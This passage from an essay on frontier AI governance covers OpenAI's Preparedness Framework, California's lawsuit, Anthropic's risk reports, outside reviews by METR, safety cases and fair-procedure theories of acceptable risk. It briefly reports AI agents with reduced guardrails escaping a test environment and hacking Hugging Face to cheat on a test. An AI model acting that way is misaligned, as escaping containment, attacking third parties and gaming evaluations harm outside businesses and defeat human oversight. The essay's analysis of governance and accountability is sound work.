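OpenAI's framework covered this situation only partly. Its clearest rule about models at the High level applies to releases, but OpenAI was running an internal test. During development, the framework requires "appropriate security controls" for models at the High level, and full safeguards only for those at the Critical level. It also requires misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale, though it is debatable whether a test counts as such use. Fortune reported in July that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented this requirement.

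The testing was also a hazard. OpenAI had reduced the agents' guardrails and relied on the isolated test environment to contain them, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. A framework that calls for realistic tests of dangerous abilities also needs strict rules about where those tests take place. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Some of the scrutiny would then happen well before release.

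### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on a law about AI. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

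Press reports of the complaint mention neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework. The state might still use them, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes. But the claim about misleading statements does not require a breach of the framework. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. A company can therefore be sued over its general safety assurances even if its framework is too vague to violate.

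In its nuisance claim, California asks a judge to weigh the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing, and argues that the harm is greater. OpenAI's framework leaves that kind of judgement to OpenAI, whereas in court both sides have to give reasons to someone outside the company.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Even if every lab has the problem, that is a better reason to sue more of them than to excuse OpenAI. The spokesman also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

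### Rules that stopped work

The best evidence that a framework can constrain a company is OpenAI's decision in August to pause work on Astra because it might have reached the Critical level. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result, which makes the pause a counterexample to Model Republic's argument that safety commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model.

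The pause came only weeks after the break-in, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, so the framework may not be the only reason for it. But the contrast with GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a clear rule constrains a developer more than an unclear one. The rule about halting at the Critical level is fairly plain, and OpenAI applied it before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the rule about misalignment was unclear, and OpenAI chose the reading that let it go ahead.

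### Why companies want discretion

Karnofsky's complaint that Anthropic's old rules were too rigid could apply to any framework, because companies write their frameworks before they know what their next model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, warns that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Discretion can also make a company more careful. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

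Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn to manage risk. It works less well when regulators and the public want to hold the company to what it wrote.

A company can have discretion and still be accountable for its decisions. A doctor may depart from a hospital's guidelines if she records her reasons and colleagues can review them. OpenAI's framework already requires a public announcement if the company lowers its safeguards because of a competitor. OpenAI could also make an announcement whenever its chief executive rejects the safety advisers' recommendation. The chief executive could still act quickly, and outsiders could see how often the advisers are overruled and why.

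### Missing theory, vague wording or weak enforcement?

Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists would all condemn letting AI agents attack another company to cheat on a test, so a lack of moral theory did not cause the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI needed better containment and monitoring, and rules that clearly covered its tests.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about wording. OpenAI could have prevented it by adding a sentence on whether the misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy. Clearer wording would do little about the chief executive's power to overrule the advisers, which is already stated clearly, or about changes that a company fails to announce, so those problems call for outside checks.

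Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the break-in a failure of governance and argues that voluntary practices cannot replace enforceable standards. But SB 53 had been in force for six months by then and already required OpenAI to follow its own framework. Enforcement would have achieved little where the framework was unclear or did not apply. A 2026 Illinois law requires outside safety auditors, who will face the same difficulty if they only check compliance with a company's framework. They would also need the technical skill to judge whether a test environment is secure.

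The missing limit on acceptable risk comes closest to a gap in moral theory. Auditors could check whether a company had kept the estimated chance of a catastrophe below a stated limit, insofar as it can be estimated, but someone would first have to choose the limit. A unifying theory could help set it only if people agreed on which theory to use. Aviation regulators have set numerical safety targets without that agreement. AI companies could set their own too, but each would profit from a lenient target, and most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say.

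## Can public argument and fair procedure replace a unifying theory?

People who cannot agree on a theory for limiting risk may still agree on who should set the limit and what reasons the decision-makers must give. Philosophers and lawyers have defended this approach for courts and health insurers. Engineers use something similar when they have to show that a nuclear plant is safe.

### Agreement without a shared theory

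The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in the 1990s about "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept the same outcome without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Two legislators can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because she thinks people have duties to nature and the other because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together in limited time. He thought that judges who rule narrowly also show respect for the losing side, since they don't tell the losers that their deepest beliefs are false.

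Toulmin saw agreements of this kind on the US National Commission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casuists think reasoning from cases is well suited to a democracy whose citizens follow different religions and theories, because such agreements are possible.

In the release case, a utilitarian might support vetted release because it saves the most lives on balance, a security official because it keeps the model from most criminals, and a hospital director because her hospital would get access. Their agreement is useful, but the developer can learn little from it about what to do with its next model, and the group includes nobody who runs a small laboratory. People can also fail to agree where they most need to. The same Commission could not settle whether researchers may expose children to more than minimal risk for the sake of other children.

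### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels had found his own theory of justice too coarse for decisions about rationing, so he worked with the physician James Sabin on an alternative. They studied how American health insurers decided which treatments to pay for. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson had similarly argued that any moral theory will leave several policies that are acceptably just, and that people then need a fair way to choose among them.

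Daniels and Sabin called their proposal accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions.

| Condition | What a health insurer must do | What it could mean in the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish its decisions and the reasons for them | Publish why it chose vetted release, including its estimate of the risk |
| Relevance | Rely on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Cite patients, public danger and fairness, but not its share price |
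| Revision and appeal | Let people challenge decisions, and change them when new evidence appears | Let a rejected laboratory appeal, and reconsider the release if safeguards fail |
| Enforcement | Submit to some regulation that ensures it meets the other three conditions | Give an outside body the power to check |

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a cancer drug because trials found it extends life by only two weeks. The patient may still think the decision is wrong, but she can see that the reason is relevant and can challenge the evidence. Daniels and Sabin thought published reasons would also come to work like case law, so that an insurer that later paid for a similar drug would have to explain the difference.

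Publicity also excludes some uses of moral theory. Rawls thought citizens of ordinary intelligence and limited leisure should be able to understand and accept the basic norms of their society. This requirement rules out what philosophers call government house utilitarianism, in which officials follow a utilitarian theory they cannot publicly admit to. It would also count against a developer that justified a release with a calculation only decision theorists could follow.

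The relevance condition screens out bad reasons, but it does not determine whether the patients' lives or the public's safety matters more, since both are relevant. A critic could fairly call it a checklist too. But Daniels and Sabin add to the four principles by explaining how to decide when relevant reasons conflict, and what the decision-maker owes to the people who lose.

### A safety case for vetted release

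Engineers meet the demand for public reasons with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers break the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, support each with evidence, and give an argument for why the evidence is good enough. AI researchers sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example that went straight from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

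The table gives a small safety case, with invented evidence, for the claim that releasing the model to vetted users is acceptably safe.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few malicious people will get access | The developer checks each applicant's identity and employer, and the testers were as skilled as likely attackers | Testers sent 500 false applications, and 5 succeeded |
| Those who do will rarely get dangerous help | The model refuses dangerous requests, and monitoring catches most people who get round the refusals | Experts made 1,000 attempts, and 20 succeeded |
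| Thieves will not steal the model | No single employee can open the files, and the hired team was as capable as likely thieves | A hired security team tried for three months and failed |
| Staff will notice failures in time | Staff review alerts daily and can cut off any user | In a drill, staff cut off a planted user within two hours |

The arguments matter as much as the numbers. Multiplying the first two failure rates is valid only if the two failures are independent, and they may not be, because someone clever enough to fool the vetting may also be better at fooling the monitors. More malicious applicants could therefore succeed than the 1 in 5,000 that multiplication gives.

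Suppose outside experts nevertheless accept all four claims and conclude that the chance of an attack that kills a billion people is at most 1 in 500,000, the higher of the two estimates for vetted release used earlier. That is at most 2,000 expected deaths, against 6,000 patients saved. To conclude that the release is "acceptably safe", the developer needs a fifth claim, that it may impose this risk on the public to save those patients. No test can support that claim. A utilitarian would accept it and a Kantian who requires actual consent would reject it, even if both agreed with every line of the table.

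The developer might borrow a standard from another industry, but applying it to a possible billion deaths would be a new moral decision. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Vetted release would meet that standard, because each person's chance of dying in the attack would be 1 in 4 million. But the standard covers the risk to one individual, which is the same whether people die one at a time or a billion die together. The regulator has a separate guideline for large accidents, but drew it up with 50 or more deaths in mind, a much smaller scale.

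Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They object mainly that developers focus their safety cases on the moment of release and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. On this view, the developer in the release case should also explain its earlier choices, such as why it did not remove the most dangerous biology from the training data. Otherwise the safety case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Following this advice would make the four claims in the table much more convincing. It would not produce the fifth, because the engineers' method itself requires someone to set an acceptable level of risk.

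### What Anthropic shows to outsiders

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in committing to public argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. For well-known biological and chemical weapons, for example, the argument should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment defends eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

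Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that such a flexible standard, which the company can revise at any time, depends on trust.

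Outside reviewers reduce the need for trust. In May, METR (2026) published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which assessed the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. According to METR, a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff was central to the company's case, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to update the public report, which is roughly what Daniels and Sabin's revision condition requires.

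The reviewers' access has since improved. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access like an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

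Greater access did not make the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

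The worry about helping others go faster is a good reason for secrecy, and Daniels and Sabin's insurers had no comparable reason. But the commercial reason supports the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety alone would have justified them. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by asking reviewers to judge whether redactions strike a reasonable balance.

The public therefore gets something closer to a second medical opinion than to a public argument. A reader learns that a competent outsider has seen the evidence and agrees that the risk is low. That is valuable on a question of fact, but less helpful on whether the benefits justify the risk, because METR's expertise in testing models gives it no special authority on how much danger the public should accept.

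### Who is missing from the decision?

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviews so far have gone beyond that minimum, but reviewers cannot stop a decision they criticise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026). After the August report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not yet done so.

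Employees have some means of objecting. At least 200 see the unredacted reports, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. People outside the company have far fewer ways to object. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic was unwilling to give them information they had requested about its safety incidents. The public did not choose the trustees, and the policy provides no appeal for a patient who wants a model released or a bystander who wants it withheld.

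Anthropic has already faced a choice much like the release case. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei said that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, to let those partners strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic gave up much of its lead by doing this, and that it gave many companies time to secure their systems. The decision may well have been right, but Anthropic chose the partners and the date, and businesses outside the group faced the same hackers without access to the models.

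### Saunders's principles for a race

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams, tried to say who should take part in such decisions. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) is about companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to do most things a human can. He asked what rules would have guided him well as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

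| Principle | What it asks of a developer or its staff |
|---|---|
| Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible | Involve legislators and, ideally, the public and other countries |
| Do not impose significant risks without overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Have independent parties review the case |
| Have an exit strategy | Write down in advance what would end the race |
| Keep accurate intelligence about the race | Check whether competitors are really close |
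| Compare the harm of losing with the risks of racing | Ask how much worse it would be if a competitor won |
| Seriously try alternatives | Negotiate even if success seems unlikely |
| Do not give power to people who cannot be held accountable | Avoid handing over a technology with no say in its use |
| Notice when you cannot uphold your principles | Consider leaving if managers hide important information |

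The principle about authority matters most here. Saunders points out that most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but wants a specific reason based on real intelligence about an enemy. At a minimum, he wants the decision to involve people with no conflict of interest. He would not rely on the company's safety staff for this, because people who have worked hard to make something safe struggle to think critically about how it could fail.

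His emphasis comes from his own experience. When OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a model at the Critical level. Saunders and others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such models unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI did so. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, so an adviser who dissented could have lost her job and been barred from explaining why. OpenAI later retreated from those agreements, and Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns.

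Saunders thinks authority is not enough without a "safety-benefits analysis" in which the benefits exceed the risks by a wide margin. A ratio of 10 might justify a release, but a ratio of 1.1 would not. On the earlier figures, general release saves at most two lives for every expected death. Vetted release saves three lives per expected death at the higher risk estimate and 12 at the lower one, so a tenfold margin would allow only vetted release, and only on the lower estimate. The margin protects against mistakes in the estimate. If the true risk were ten times the lower estimate, vetted release would still save 6,000 people against 5,000 expected deaths. But a utilitarian who trusted the higher estimate would release the model to vetted users anyway, to save a net 4,000 lives. The size of the margin is a moral choice, and no procedure has produced it.

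Saunders wrote that calculations before the first atomic test showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not ignite the atmosphere. A reader commented that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test, which they would not have done if they had been satisfied. The correction is small but awkward for Saunders, who offers the test as a risk he might have accepted because the evidence was overwhelming. If the physicists had doubts, his principle might have forbidden the test, so people who agree that the evidence must be overwhelming still need someone to decide when it is.

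He hoped a government body could do this. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's attorney general. Anthropic successfully argued for removing it, partly on the grounds that its mandate was vague and it might harm start-ups. Saunders thought Anthropic should have tried to improve the division instead. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to block model releases.

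### Should regulators write principles or rules?

A regulator with that power would have to tell developers what it expects. GovAI's *From Principles to Rules* compares setting broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with setting specific rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its aims, but they cost more to enforce.

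The paper recommends starting with principles while regulators closely watch how developers comply and quickly build their own expertise. Regulation should then probably become more rule-based. This process resembles specification, carried out over years by an institution with the authority to settle disagreements.

The advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The last assumption is plausible, but developers also gain from a lenient reading of any principle. OpenAI interpreted its own unclear rule in its favour when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If regulators adopt the principles and put off building expertise, companies will in practice regulate themselves.

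Detailed rules would not remove the problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argues that people need to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined people can game any rule. That is probably true, but outsiders can observe a broken rule much more easily than a weak culture.

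Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case is supposed to leave engineers free to show safety in whatever way suits their system. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting the maximum acceptable risk by rule and letting each developer argue, in its own way, that its system's risk is below that level. The regulator would then be responsible for the missing fifth claim, rather than the company that profits from it.

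### When a fair procedure gets it wrong

A regulator or panel could meet all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions and still approve a disastrous release. In the 1990s, many American insurers paid for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for women with breast cancer. Courts heard patients' appeals and sometimes sided with them. Randomised trials later found that women who had this treatment lived no longer than those who had standard treatment.

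Rawls distinguished procedures that make a result fair from procedures that only tend to find the right one. If people gamble fairly, whoever wins is entitled to the money, and there is no separate standard for who should have won. A criminal trial is different, because a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The release case is more like a trial. If the model helps someone kill a billion people, the fact that the panel heard from everyone will not justify the release.

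Panel members also need moral principles, and perhaps a theory, to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They can't answer that it is acceptable if the panel approves it, because the panel's approval depends on their judgments. Fair procedure therefore can't replace moral reasoning, though it may remove the need for everyone to reason from the same theory.

The choice of procedure raises its own moral questions. Suppose a panel has 12 seats to divide between 100,000 patients, one in ten of whom would be saved by general release, and the 8 billion people an attack could threaten. If seats are proportional to each group's size, the patients get none. If seats are proportional to each group's expected loss of life, which is how a utilitarian would weigh the groups, the patients get 4, because at the higher risk they stand to lose 10,000 lives and the public 20,000. If seats go to the individuals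 with the most at stake, as in ex ante contractualism, the patients get nearly all of them. Requiring unanimity would give every member a veto, which is close to the Kantian demand for consent. Future people get no seats under any of these rules unless someone represents them.

Defenders of fair procedure can reply that people need not settle all this to improve on current practice. Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists can all accept that nobody should be the sole judge of a risk they profit from, and that the people exposed to a risk should be told the reasons for it. This is an incompletely theorised agreement about procedure. It rules out leaving the decision to a developer's chief executive, but does not settle how many seats the patients should have.

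Defenders of fair procedure can also point out that a unifying theory needs procedures. Even if everyone were a utilitarian, someone would still have to estimate the chance of an attack, and the public would still have reason to want that person to be independent of the company. So the objection that procedures depend on contested choices applies to both sides.

Another reply is that fair procedures let people correct their mistakes. The insurers, for example, could stop paying for transplants once the trials were complete. This is a strong argument for procedures that decide which laboratories get access, since a developer that wrongly rejects a laboratory today can admit it next month. It is a much weaker argument for procedures that decide on the release itself, because nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall a stolen model. People who object to a release therefore need to be heard before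 it happens.
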